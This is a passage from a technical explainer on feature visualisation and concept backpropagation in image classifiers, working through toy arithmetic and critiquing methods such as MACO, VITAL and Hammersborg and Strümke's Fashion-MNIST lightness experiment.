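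5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until T reaches a chosen value or a set number of steps has passed.

Without constraints, one update is x ← x + η∇T(x), where η is the step size. The targets that matter here are:

- for a unit, its activation, T(x) = a(x), usually averaged over all positions if the unit is a convolutional filter;
- for a concept vector v, the component of the layer's activations along it, T(x) = h(x) · v;
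- for a linear probe, its reading, T(x) = w · h(x) + b.

Generating an input that maximises a probe gives the same picture as generating one for its concept vector. The vector v is w scaled to length 1, and b doesn't depend on the image, so the two gradients differ only in length. The probe's gradient has one entry per pixel. These entries are the probe's effective input weights, and in a network with ReLU units they change from image to image.

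Maximising a linear probe's reading is an odd goal for lightness, because the reading can rise past 1, the highest lightness an image can have. An experimenter can stop the ascent when the reading reaches 1, or minimise (T(x) − 1)². Concept backpropagation also aims for a chosen reading, and it limits how far the input may change.

An image that maximises one unit or probe can also raise others. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of an image that maximises the "hartebeest" class unit, which is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too because the two antelopes look alike. Similarly, an image that maximises a lightness probe will probably also raise the reading of a mean-intensity probe. Holding that reading fixed during the ascent would make the image more specific to lightness.

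Ascents from different random noise images often end in similar pictures. Starting from a real photograph can produce an adversarial example, which looks almost unchanged but gets a different label. The survey mentions a photograph of a school bus that a network classified as an ostrich after such a change.

A single generated image can also be misleading if the unit responds to several kinds of image. Olah and colleagues generated an image for one unit that seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then generated several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The unit's top-activating examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, the added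 term can introduce unrelated details just to make the images differ.

### Why unconstrained pictures are mostly noise

Consider a probe for mean intensity on images of 784 pixels. The correct effective input weights are 1/784 for every pixel. Call this vector u. Its length is

‖u‖ = √(784 × (1/784)²) = 1/28.

Suppose the probe's actual weights are g = u + e, where e is an error perpendicular to u and three times as long, so ‖e‖ = 3/28. One step of gradient ascent changes the image by ηg. The probe's reading then rises by

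ηg · g = η(‖u‖² + ‖e‖²) = η(1/784 + 9/784) = 10η/784.

The true mean rises by

ηg · u = η‖u‖² = η/784.

So the reading rises ten times as much as the mean. In general, if the error is k times as long as the correct vector, the reading rises 1 + k² times as much as the mean.

One error of this kind is a checkerboard with one pixel per square, where e is +3/784 on the white squares and −3/784 on the black ones. The probe's weights are then 4/784 on the white squares and −2/784 on the black ones. With η = 19.6, each step adds 0.1 to the white squares and subtracts 0.05 from the black ones. The table shows the ascent from a uniform grey image, with pixel values clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

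| Steps | White squares | Black squares | True mean | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

After five steps the white squares can't get any brighter, so the ascent only darkens the black ones. The true mean falls back to where it began while the reading keeps rising. The probe gives a correct reading of 1 for an entirely white image, which has the highest possible mean, but gives 2 for the checkerboard.

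This probe can still score very well on real images. Its error on an image x is e · x, which is 3/784 times the difference between the sum of the white squares and the sum of the black ones. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the two sums nearly cancel. Pair each white square with the black square beside it, which gives 392 pairs, and suppose the differences within pairs are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the probe's error is then

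(3/784) × √392 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0076.

If the mean intensity of the images has a standard deviation of 0.1, R² is 1 − (0.0076/0.1)², or about 0.994. Held-out images are as smooth as the training images, so they don't reveal the error either. An error confined to pixels that are black in every image can't be detected in those images, because the pixels contribute nothing to the reading until an optimiser brightens them.

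Images of random noise expose the probe's error, e · x. If every pixel varies independently by the same amount, the variance of e · x is nine times the variance of the mean, so R² is 1 − 9 = −8. Activation maximisation often starts from such images, where this probe is least reliable. Testing a probe on noise before maximising its output would take little work.

Real networks, which are nonlinear, produce similar patterns. Olah and colleagues report that unconstrained ascent gives images dominated by fine, meaningless patterns, even with a carefully chosen step size. They don't fully understand why, but think pooling and convolutions that skip positions are an important part of the cause. With max pooling over 2 × 2 blocks, for example, the gradient reaches one position in each block and is zero at the other three. Each such layer can add a checkerboard pattern to the gradient.

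### Penalties and random shifts

The oldest remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) from the target, so the optimiser maximises T(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the penalty's strength. A norm penalty, commonly the sum of the squared intensities, discourages extreme pixel values.

This penalty is a poor fit for brightness, because it pulls every pixel towards black. Suppose a perfect probe reads mean intensity and the pixels run from 0 to 1. For each pixel, the optimum lies where the gain of 1/784 equals the penalty's slope of 2λxᵢ, so

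xᵢ = 1 / (2 × 784 × λ).

At λ = 0.001 the result is a uniform grey of 0.64, and at λ = 0.002 it is 0.32. The experimenter's choice of λ therefore determines how bright the "brightest" image is. If the program first subtracts the mean of the training images, the penalty pulls the image towards that mean instead of black. The penalty doesn't solve the noise problem either, because with the faulty probe above and λ = 0.001, the optimum is still the checkerboard of pure white and pure black.

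A smoothness penalty such as total variation works better on this example. One version of total variation sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which form 1,512 pairs in a 28 × 28 image. With λ = 0.01, the best two-shade checkerboard has a mean of 0.98, and its neighbouring pixels differ by only 0.03. The penalty nearly removes the error but doesn't stop the mean from rising, because brightening the whole image doesn't change the differences.

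Thresholded lightness is more vulnerable to smoothing, which blurs a garment's outline. For example, a white square of 10 × 10 pixels on a black background has a lightness of 1. Replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it keeps the mean intensity the same but spreads grey one pixel beyond the square, so 144 pixels are not black. Only 96 of them are above 0.5, since the square's corners drop to 0.44. Lightness falls to 96/144, or about 0.67. A smooth generated image may therefore have a low lightness because of its soft edges, even if its centre is white. With colour images, smoothness penalties favour large areas of one colour, which can exaggerate a colour's share of the picture.

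Random shifts, often called jitter, are less intrusive because they favour neither light nor dark images and don't alter any colour. Before each step, the program moves the image by a random number of pixels, computes the gradient for the moved image, and applies it to the corresponding original pixels. In the checkerboard example, half of the shifts swap the white and black squares, so each pixel's average weight becomes (4/784 − 2/784)/2 = 1/784, which is the correct value.

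Jitter only removes errors that change within the range of the shifts. If the probe's error were +3/784 on the top half of the image and −3/784 on the bottom half, shifts of one or two pixels would barely reduce it, and the ascent would make the top white and the bottom black. Jitter also doesn't remove an error that is the same everywhere, such as too much weight on the green channel.

Olah and colleagues combined two rounds of jitter, of up to 16 and 8 pixels, with small random rotations and changes of size, over 2,560 steps. Fashion-MNIST images are only 28 pixels wide, so a 16-pixel shift would push most of the garment out of the frame, and the range would have to be much smaller. Random changes of brightness or colour would be a mistake here, because they favour images whose activation doesn't depend on the property under test.

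### Working with waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark stripes fall. The finest possible wave is a checkerboard. The coarsest, called the zero-frequency term, has no stripes, and its magnitude is the sum of the image's pixel values.

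Olah and colleagues adjust the waves that make up the image rather than its pixels, and scale them so that broad patterns develop faster than fine ones. They also measure how the red, green and blue values correlate in the training images, since these values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, and take steps in a colour space without those correlations. These changes alter the route to the maximum but not the maximum itself, so a picture from an unfinished ascent depends on the route. Olah and colleagues note that the image keeps improving as they greatly increase the number of steps.

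Optimising in a decorrelated space can have a large effect on colour. Suppose the three colour channels have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9 with one another. In pixel space, a gradient of (1, 0, 0) brightens only the red channel, but in the decorrelated space it produces a step in the direction (1, 0.9, 0.9), which is nearly grey. Starting from mid-grey, a pixel-space step that adds 0.3 to red raises red's share of total intensity from 0.33 to 0.44. The decorrelated step also adds 0.27 each to green and blue, so red's share rises only to 0.34. A pale result could therefore mean that the unit hardly responds to red, or that the optimiser stopped early.

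Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that scaling the waves was not enough for a modern vision transformer. They generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared the average strength of each wave with its strength in real photographs. The generated images had far too much fine detail, which had not happened with older networks such as VGG.

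Their method, MACO, fixes every wave's magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases. The reasoning is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. If r is the list of average magnitudes and φ the list of phases, the image is

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. MACO also adds random noise and crops the image at random during the ascent, with crops that cover about a quarter of the picture on average. These additions limit how strongly the image activates its target. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency mask, the crops and the noise one after another, the average class score rose from 5.12 to 11.7.

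MACO is unsuitable for testing mean intensity because it fixes the zero-frequency magnitude, which fixes the sum of the pixels. Before any rescaling or clipping, every image it produces has the same mean, whatever the target. Contrast is also fixed, because the sum of the squared magnitudes equals n times the sum of the squared pixel values, and the mean and the sum of squares together determine the standard deviation. With the faulty probe above, MACO could raise the reading only through the error e, since the correct part of the reading can't change. For colour images, if MACO fixes the magnitudes separately for red, green and blue, each channel's share of total intensity is fixed too.

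Thresholded lightness can still change when the mean and contrast are fixed. The 4 × 4 garment from earlier has a mean of 0.28, a contrast of 0.30 and a lightness of 0.40. An image with about 46 per cent of its pixels at 0.61 and the rest black has the same mean and contrast but a lightness of 1. MACO also fixes the magnitudes of all the other waves, so it may be unable to produce such an image, and a failure to increase lightness would be hard to interpret. Leaving the zero-frequency magnitude free would let the mean change, but not the contrast. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

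### Learned image generators

A stronger constraint is to let a second network draw the picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code y of 4,096 numbers into an image. It had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, and to make its output hard to tell from real photographs. They then kept G fixed and optimised the code:

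maximise a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005.

They also clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs. The optimiser can produce only images that the generator can output, which rules out most noise. The images have realistic colours and shapes, but either could come from the generator instead of the network under study.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this for colour. They kept the same generator but trained a new CaffeNet on 2,000 classes, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of copies with the colour channels swapped. The generated images had natural colours for the ordinary classes and swapped colours for the altered ones. Networks trained on blurred or cut-up photographs gave corresponding results. So the generator doesn't simply impose natural colours, at least when the network has learned strikingly unnatural ones.

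The comparison was made by eye and provides little evidence about smaller distortions. It provides no evidence about brightness, because swapping channels doesn't change the sum of the three values at each pixel. Training one group of classes on darkened photographs would test brightness in the same way.

A generator trained on Fashion-MNIST would have its own limits. Its training images would include few garments at the dark end of the stored scale. If it tends to produce soft edges, it would lower thresholded lightness, just as blurring does. It might also add sleeves to a light area because light areas in its training images usually have sleeves. Sleeves in a picture made without a generator would be evidence that the unit responds to them, but with a generator they could come from either network.

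### Matching the statistics of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimise an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of chosen reference images, rather than maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random pictures of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most.

The comparison ignores where in the picture each activation occurs. Suppose one channel has the values (3, 0, 1) at three positions in the generated image and (2, 5, 4) in a reference. The program sorts both lists and pairs them by rank, so 3 should become 5, 0 should become 2, and 1 should become 4. The loss is the mean squared difference between (3, 0, 1) and (5, 2, 4), which is (4 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 5.7. With several references, the program averages their sorted lists first.

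For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. A unit that responds to animals' ears may have grass in most of its reference patches, and without the weighting, the generated image would probably contain grass too. They do the same for concept vectors by starting the relevance calculation from the vector's weights, and they add small norm and smoothness penalties.

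Pairing by rank affects brightness because a perfect match gives each channel the same average as in the references. In a convolutional layer without ReLU, a filter's summed outputs usually determine the sum of the pixels, as shown earlier, so a perfect match there would fix the image's mean intensity. *VITAL* compares the outputs of whole blocks, which are non-linear, and its relevance weights weaken the connection further, but its images should still be roughly as light as the references. If the references are light T-shirts, the result will probably be a light T-shirt, whether the unit responds to lightness, to T-shirts or to both.

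Colour has the same problem. Görgün and colleagues want to discourage artificial colours that activate a unit strongly but don't occur in real pictures. This makes sense for producing a recognisable image, but it is the wrong choice for testing whether a unit prefers a more saturated green than any photograph contains. The method also uses real images to make the generated one, so some resemblance to training examples is guaranteed in any later comparison.

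For any of these methods, an experimenter can measure how much of the result comes from the constraint. After every step, the concept function gives the image's true lightness or colour proportion, which can be plotted beside the probe's reading. Running the same procedure with random concept vectors shows what values the constraint tends to produce by itself. If a lightness probe gives images with a lightness of 0.8, and random concept vectors give 0.75 on average, most of that lightness is not due to the probe. For lightness and colour, jitter with a mild smoothness penalty seems the safest starting point. A learned generator can then show whether the result holds under a stronger constraint.

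### Minimising as well as maximising

Some units respond to darkness, or to the absence of a colour, and maximising them gives a poor idea of what they do. Suppose a unit computes

a(x) = max(0, 0.8 − m(x)),

where m is mean intensity. The image that maximises it is completely black, which could easily look like a failed run. Minimising the activation itself doesn't help much, since the gradient becomes zero once the mean reaches 0.8. Minimising the value before the ReLU step, 0.8 − m(x), continues to a white image and makes the relationship clear.

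Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. A unit can do this by combining a negative weight on a detector of the concept with positive activation from elsewhere.

They show this with small images that do or don't contain a green pixel. Every image also has 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, so only the green pixel distinguishes the classes. They trained a two-layer network and examined the output for "no green pixel". That output had a positive connection to a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative one to a channel that responds to green. The patches that activated it most contained only red and blue pixels, so a researcher who looked only at those might call it a red and blue detector. The patches that activated it least contained the green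 pixel.

The effect also occurs in networks trained on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The table gives the average activation afterwards.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
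| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation by 10 per cent, and one of the least activating patches lowered it by 68 per cent. A patch that only failed to activate the channel should have had about the same effect as a random one, so the least activating patches contain something that suppresses the channel. The effect is smaller in the vision transformer. The experiment doesn't show how often the suppressing feature is a colour or a shade. In the examples Hesse and colleagues picture, it is usually a feature of a similar class. One channel responds to Border Collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

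Their experiment with skin lesions does involve coloured objects. They built a training set in which every benign lesion appeared beside a colourful patch and no malignant one did. Discouraging the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign" only partly worked. When they reversed the pattern in the test images, the network recognised 17 per cent of the malignant lesions with a patch, because it still treated the patch as evidence against "malignant". Discouraging both uses raised this to 43 per cent, so some of the dependence probably remained. Maximising the "malignant" output would be unlikely to reveal this dependence, since the ideal image for that output contains no patch.

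Minimisation needs the same precautions as maximisation. With the faulty probe for mean intensity, unconstrained minimisation gives the opposite checkerboard, with the black squares at 1 and the white squares at 0. The probe's reading is −1 for this image and 2 for the maximum, but the true mean is 0.5 in both, so images that look like opposites can have the same amount of the property.

In Fashion-MNIST, even a reliable preference for black pixels is ambiguous. The stored images are negatives, so black can mean pale cloth, empty background or the absence of a garment. To distinguish these, an experimenter could darken the stored pixels inside a garment without changing its outline, and separately shrink the garment without changing its shade. A unit that responds to pale cloth should react to the first edit.

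## Maximising lightness in a Fashion-MNIST classifier

Most of the methods in the previous section start from noise and maximise an activation or a reading. Concept backpropagation starts from an image of a real garment and looks for the smallest change that makes a lightness probe return a chosen value. Hammersborg and Strümke present it as a way to see what information a network depends on to represent a concept. In their clothing experiment, the search changes an autoencoder's code instead of the pixels. This avoids noise in the final picture, but makes it harder to tell which of the picture's features come from the classifier.

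### The objective

For an input s, the method looks for a change s* that minimises

λ₁|P(L(s ⊙ s*)) − o| + λ₂ dist(s, s*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- s ⊙ s* is the changed input. The operator ⊙ stands for whatever way of combining the two suits the data, and for a list of measurements it is ordinary addition.
- L is the hidden layer, so L(s ⊙ s*) is the layer's activations for the changed input. (Earlier sections used L for lightness, which is f in this one.)
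- P is the probe, and P(L(s ⊙ s*)) is its reading.
- o is the reading that the experimenter wants.
- dist(s, s*) measures how far the changed input is from the original.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are weights of zero or more.

The classifier and the probe stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts s*. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which s* is best, because doubling both doubles the objective for every s*.

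"Maximising" is slightly misleading, since the first term is smallest when the reading equals o and grows when the reading exceeds it. The choice of o matters for lightness because the probe was presumably linear, so its reading can rise past 1. A target of 1 corresponds to a completely light garment, while a target of 2 would keep driving the search after every garment pixel was white. They don't give the target they used.

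### Why the search left the pixels

Hammersborg and Strümke first tried changing the pixels directly. In preliminary experiments, some of the changes that satisfied the probe were just large amounts of faint noise, which did not help explain how the network represents the concept in ordinary images. They attribute this to the difference in size between the image and the hidden layer.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The first layer of the small convolutional classifier described earlier has 2,880 activations, more than the 784 input pixels, yet a search could exploit a probe on that layer in the same way. This is because the probe returns a single number, which can be raised by changing the 784 pixels in many different ways.

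The distance term also favours noise. Suppose the reading is linear in the pixels with gradient g, and the distance is the length of the change, ‖s*‖₂. The shortest change that raises the reading by an amount Δ is

s* = Δg / ‖g‖²,

which copies every error in g into the picture. Take the faulty mean-intensity probe from the previous section, with weights of 4/784 on the white squares of a checkerboard and −2/784 on the black ones. There are two ways to raise its reading by 0.3:

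| Change | Length of the change | Rise in the reading | Rise in the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 added to every pixel | 8.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 added to white squares, 0.06 taken from black ones | 2.66 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The faint checkerboard is less than a third as long, so a search that penalises length will choose it. Asking for a picture close to the original therefore favours noise in this case.

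For images, Hammersborg and Strümke moved the search into the code of a convolutional autoencoder. With E as the encoder and D as the decoder, the two adjustable parts of the objective become

s ⊙ s* = D(E(s) + s*)

dist(s, s*) = ‖D(E(s) + s*) − s‖₂.

The classifier still receives a full image, but the search can only reach images that the decoder can produce. A decoder trained to produce images of clothes can rarely produce a faint checkerboard.

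### One garment from code to reading

The 4 × 4 garment from earlier has four bright pixels in the middle (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6) and six dim ones around them, which average 0.25. A toy autoencoder and a toy classifier are enough to follow it through the method:

1. The encoder computes the average of the bright pixels and the average of the dim ones, so E(s) = (0.75, 0.25).
2. The search adds a change to the code. With s* = (0.15, 0.35), the new code is (0.90, 0.60).
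3. The decoder paints the four middle pixels at 0.90 and the six others at 0.60, and leaves the background black.
4. The classifier's layer has two units. One computes the average of the ten garment pixels, which is now 0.72, and the other computes the difference between the two shades, which is 0.30.
5. The probe subtracts a tenth of the second activation from the first and returns 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69.

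For the unchanged code, the activations are 0.45 and 0.50, and the reading is 0.40. Backpropagating through the probe, the layer and the decoder gives a gradient of (0.3, 0.7) for the reading with respect to the code. The change in step 2 is half this gradient.

At a threshold of 0.5, the change raises the true lightness from 0.4 to 1, because all ten pixels now exceed the threshold, but the reading is only 0.69. With a target of 1 and a small λ₂, the search would keep whitening a garment that already has the highest possible lightness.

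In this example, the reconstruction is 0.32 away from the original even when s* is zero, because the decoder replaces each pixel with the average of its group. The change in step 2 increases the distance to 0.96.

The next table gives the best solution to this toy example for each of the three values of λ₂ that Hammersborg and Strümke compare, assuming that the decoder can't output values above 1. The target is 1 and λ₁ = 1.

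| λ₂ | Middle pixels | Outer pixels | Reading | True lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 5.0 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

The change is nearly all or nothing. At 0.1, the gain in the reading exceeds the penalty for whitening the garment all the way to the target. At 0.75, the search stops almost where it began, and the lightness doesn't change.

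### The definition of lightness

Hammersborg and Strümke define lightness as the "ratio of non-black pixels to pixels with magnitude above a certain threshold". Taken literally, this is the inverted fraction mentioned earlier, and it gives the 4 × 4 garment a score of 10/4 = 2.5. Brightening a fifth pixel past the threshold lowers the score to 2, and brightening all ten lowers it to 1, the minimum. A garment with no pixel above the threshold has no score, because the formula divides by zero. Maximising the ratio would darken the garment until only one pixel remained above the threshold, for a score of 10.

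Hammersborg and Strümke most likely meant bright pixels divided by non-black ones. A probe trained on the literal ratio would lead the search to darker pictures, which would be visible in the results. The code they published with the paper probably shows which ratio produced the labels and what threshold they chose.

Because the stored images are negatives, a successful maximisation with the likely formula produces a brighter picture of what would be a darker garment.

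### What the experiment found

The experiment used a probe on an intermediate layer of a Fashion-MNIST classifier and a convolutional autoencoder to embed the images. The results are pictures of garments beside their maximised versions, and Hammersborg and Strümke report that every sample was maximised successfully.

They don't define success, which could mean either that the reading reached the target or that the picture looks lighter. The toy example shows that one can happen without the other. Judging by eye is especially risky when the experimenter chose the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that users of such probes are prone to confirmation bias because they know in advance what the probe is supposed to have learned.

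The most useful missing number is the lightness of each garment before and after the change, which would take almost no work to compute with the small cutoff for black suggested earlier. The paper also omits the probe's score on held-out images, so readers can't tell how well the probe tracked lightness even on ordinary garments. It doesn't give the threshold either, so nobody can recompute the labels from the paper alone.

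Hammersborg and Strümke also don't say which layer they probed. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), images generated from concept vectors for "car" in a ResNet-50 showed box-like shapes unrecognisable as cars at earlier layers and whole sections of cars at later ones. A lightness probe could likewise respond to bright patches in one layer and to light T-shirts in another.

For one garment, they show how the result depends on the weights, fixing λ₁ at 1.0 and setting λ₂ to 0.1, 0.75 and 5.0. They describe the three pictures as wildly different and acknowledge that it can be hard to balance showing the concept against preserving the original. They also see an advantage in this, because the method takes little compute and experimenters can generate many pictures with different weights.

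Each picture appears without its reading or lightness, so a reader can't tell whether the heavier weights still reached the target or stopped well short of it, as in the toy example. The weights are also hard to interpret by themselves, because the text describes the distance as a squared difference but the printed formula has no square, and a program that averages over 784 pixels instead of summing would make the same λ₂ much weaker. Plotting measured lightness against distance for many garments and a range of weights would avoid having to choose one picture.

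### Housing data

Hammersborg and Strümke also tested the method on a small network trained on California housing data, and this time they reported numerical results. The input has only six features, each describing a group of homes, so they changed the features directly, without an autoencoder. The concept was the average number of bedrooms divided by the average number of household members. Both weights were 1. The table gives the changes for five samples.

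| Feature | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | +1.560 | +0.811 | +1.803 | +0.000 | +0.001 |
| Household members | −0.223 | −1.216 | −5.696 | −0.798 | −17.494 |
| Rooms | +8.999 | +5.067 | +1.797 | −0.003 | −0.007 |
| Median income | −0.009 | +0.000 | +0.000 | +0.013 | +1.125 |
| House age | +0.000 | +0.003 | +0.057 | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Population | +0.121 | +0.126 | −0.567 | +0.003 | −0.061 |

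Household size fell in every sample and the number of bedrooms rose clearly in three, as the concept requires. But the total number of rooms also rose in those three, and in two of them it rose about six times as much as the number of bedrooms. Hammersborg and Strümke interpret this as entanglement and suggest treating rooms, bedrooms and household size together, even when a probe for the ratio works well.

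The evidence is fairly direct, because changing the number of rooms adds to the distance without affecting the true ratio. If the search had converged, it would change the number of rooms only if that raised the reading. The dependence could still come from the probe instead of the network, since homes with more bedrooms usually have more rooms and a probe can use one to predict the other.

A linear probe fitted to the six raw features would help separate these explanations. Its gradient is the same for every sample, so the search would change the features in the same proportions each time. The proportions in the table vary widely, and the rooms feature hardly changes in the last two samples. The network's nonlinearity therefore probably affects the result, though perhaps only because a ratio is nonlinear.

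The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret. Hammersborg and Strümke normalised the data for training and don't say whether the table uses normalised or original units. They also omit the starting values, so readers can't check how much the ratio rose, or whether a household that lost 17.494 members had that many to begin with. Normalisation also determines how large a step the search needs to remove one person compared with adding one bedroom, which influences which features it changes.

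### Loopiness and chess

Hammersborg and Strümke probed the autoencoder's latent code for the "loopiness" of MNIST digits. This experiment had no classifier, so the pictures can't show how a digit classifier represents loops. If the probe is applied directly to the changed code, its output rises fastest in the same direction for every digit, and the decoder determines what a step in that direction looks like.

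Hammersborg and Strümke report that maximisation succeeded for all the digits, but many looked very different from the originals. This may be because the loopiness label depends only on which digit the image shows, so the surest way to make a 1 loopy is to turn it into another digit. Lightness, by contrast, varies within each class of garment, so a coat can become lighter and still be a coat.

Hammersborg and Strümke's third case was a network that plays chess on a 6 × 6 board, with a threat to a queen as the concept. The search could only add or remove whole pieces, and a separately trained network penalised illegal positions. Many of the resulting positions also contained changes unrelated to the queen, and at least one failed to produce the threat. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the constraints caused these problems, rather than the way the network represents the threat. The autoencoder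 in the clothing experiment is also a second network that constrains the search, so it could likewise be the cause of any unexpected change to a garment.

### What the decoder adds

The decoder's effect on a small step has a simple formula. Let g be the gradient of the reading with respect to the pixels. Let J be a table with one row per pixel and one column per number in the code, in which each entry is the rate at which that pixel brightens as that number rises. A step of size η in pixel space changes the picture by ηg. A step in the code changes the code by ηJᵀg, and so changes the picture by approximately

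ηJJᵀg.

The matrix JJᵀ depends on the decoder and the current code, but not on the classifier.

Suppose raising one number in the code by 1 brightens four body pixels by 1 each and two sleeve pixels by 0.5 each. Suppose also that the classifier's reading depends only on the body pixels, with a gradient of 0.1 for each. Then Jᵀg = 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so a step with η = 1 brightens each body pixel by 0.4 and each sleeve pixel by 0.2. The picture gains sleeves even though the reading doesn't depend on them.

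The same multiplication also removes noise. If the gradient for the four body pixels is 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, then Jᵀg = 0 and the picture doesn't change. An experimenter can't remove noise this way without also getting the sleeves, because both effects come from the decoder brightening certain pixels together.

### Separating the decoder from the classifier

The first control is to decode the unchanged code and use the result, D(E(s)), as the "before" picture. Any blur or lost detail in it comes from the autoencoder alone. *FeatInv* (2025) makes a similar comparison with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise. It reduces a concept's strength in a network's features to 25 per cent, then generates one image from the original features and one from the altered features. It uses the same random seeds for both to keep random variation out of the comparison. An ordinary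 autoencoder has no such variation, so decoding both codes is enough.

This control doesn't detect the sleeves in the example above, because they appear only when the code changes. An experimenter can test where they come from by repeating the search without the classifier. The new search would use the same autoencoder and distance term, but raise a soft count of bright pixels computed directly from the decoded picture. Both searches should stop at the same measured lightness. If sleeves appear in both sets of pictures, the decoder is enough to explain them. If they appear only with the classifier, they must come from the classifier or its probe.

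Repeating the search with an untrained classifier and a newly fitted probe would then show whether training matters. Another check would be to repeat it with a second autoencoder, trained on garments re-rendered so that shade and shape are unrelated. Features of the picture that disappear with the new decoder probably came from the original decoder.

The probe needs a control as well, because it may have learned mean intensity instead of lightness. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues offer a way to remove an unwanted cue. If v is the concept vector and u is the vector for the cue, both of length 1, they compute

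v − (u · v)u,

which has no component along u. They did this for "car", with a vector from their false-alarm probe as u. Images generated from the original vector contained vegetation and stretches of road, and these were far less prominent after the subtraction.

For lightness, u could be the vector for mean intensity. If u and the lightness vector are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8, subtracting the lightness vector's component along u leaves a vector of length 0.6, which an experimenter could maximise instead. The subtraction can also remove part of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that training the probe on harder counterexamples may work better. For lightness, the earlier pixel edits that change only the mean intensity would provide these counterexamples.

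### Generating the picture without an autoencoder

Strümke's later work on image probes doesn't use the autoencoder or cite the 2023 paper on concept backpropagation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues start from a random image and randomly rotate, resize and crop it during the search to suppress noise. The resulting images therefore can't contain features from a decoder, although the random changes introduce biases of their own.

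Their objective would be a poor choice for lightness, however. With h(x) as the layer's activations, they maximise

h(x) · v / ‖h(x)‖,

which divides by the length of the activation vector. In a network with ReLU units and no biases, doubling every pixel doubles every activation, so the numerator and the denominator both double and the score stays the same. The search would have no reason to brighten the image as a whole. Biases weaken this effect but don't necessarily remove it. *Explaining Explainability* maximises h(x) · v without the division, which keeps the effect of brightness and is closer to the reading that concept backpropagation uses.

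In their September 2023 chess paper, Hammersborg and Strümke argue that methods based on altering the input are poorly suited to chess, because moving a single piece can transform a position and it is unclear what counts as a small change. They instead train a second network to hide as much of the board as possible while a copy of the chess model learns to reproduce the original model's move probabilities. The hidden parts of the board can't influence the copy's output.

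On Fashion-MNIST, a mask like this would show which pixels a classifier can do without, without drawing any new ones. But it would test a retrained copy instead of the original classifier, and a map of important pixels would not show whether they matter because of their lightness or because of the outline they form.

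## Comparing generated inputs with real training examples

Hammersborg and Strümke give no measurements with their Fashion-MNIST pictures. A short program could measure each generated picture and compare it with the garments in the training set.

### What each kind of picture can show

A top-activating example is a real image, so the classifier could well be given similar images in use. But it shows a whole garment, whose sleeves and patterns, as well as its lightness, might raise a lightness probe's reading. Searching the dataset also can't show how the probe behaves at a lightness of 0.9 if no training garment has a lightness above 0.8.

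A generated input has neither of these limits, but the optimiser may have raised the probe's reading by exploiting the probe's errors, producing an image unlike any the classifier will receive.

Real examples are more informative when the property can be computed, because a program can rank all 60,000 Fashion-MNIST training images by measured lightness and by the probe's reading. If the top 100 images in each ranking have 80 in common, the probe's top images are mostly there because they are light. If they have five in common, something other than lightness explains most of the probe's top 100. Two unrelated lists would share only 100 × 100 / 60,000, or about 0.17 images on average, so even five would be far more than chance.

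### Measured value, probe reading and training range

For a generated picture x, the check needs three things:

1. the measured value f(x), which the formula gives directly from the pixels;
2. the probe's reading for the same picture;
3. the range of f over the training images.

In a hypothetical example, a search starts from a garment whose measured lightness and probe reading are both 0.4. It ends with a picture that the probe reads as 0.9 but whose measured lightness is 0.5. The lightest training garment has a lightness of 0.8.

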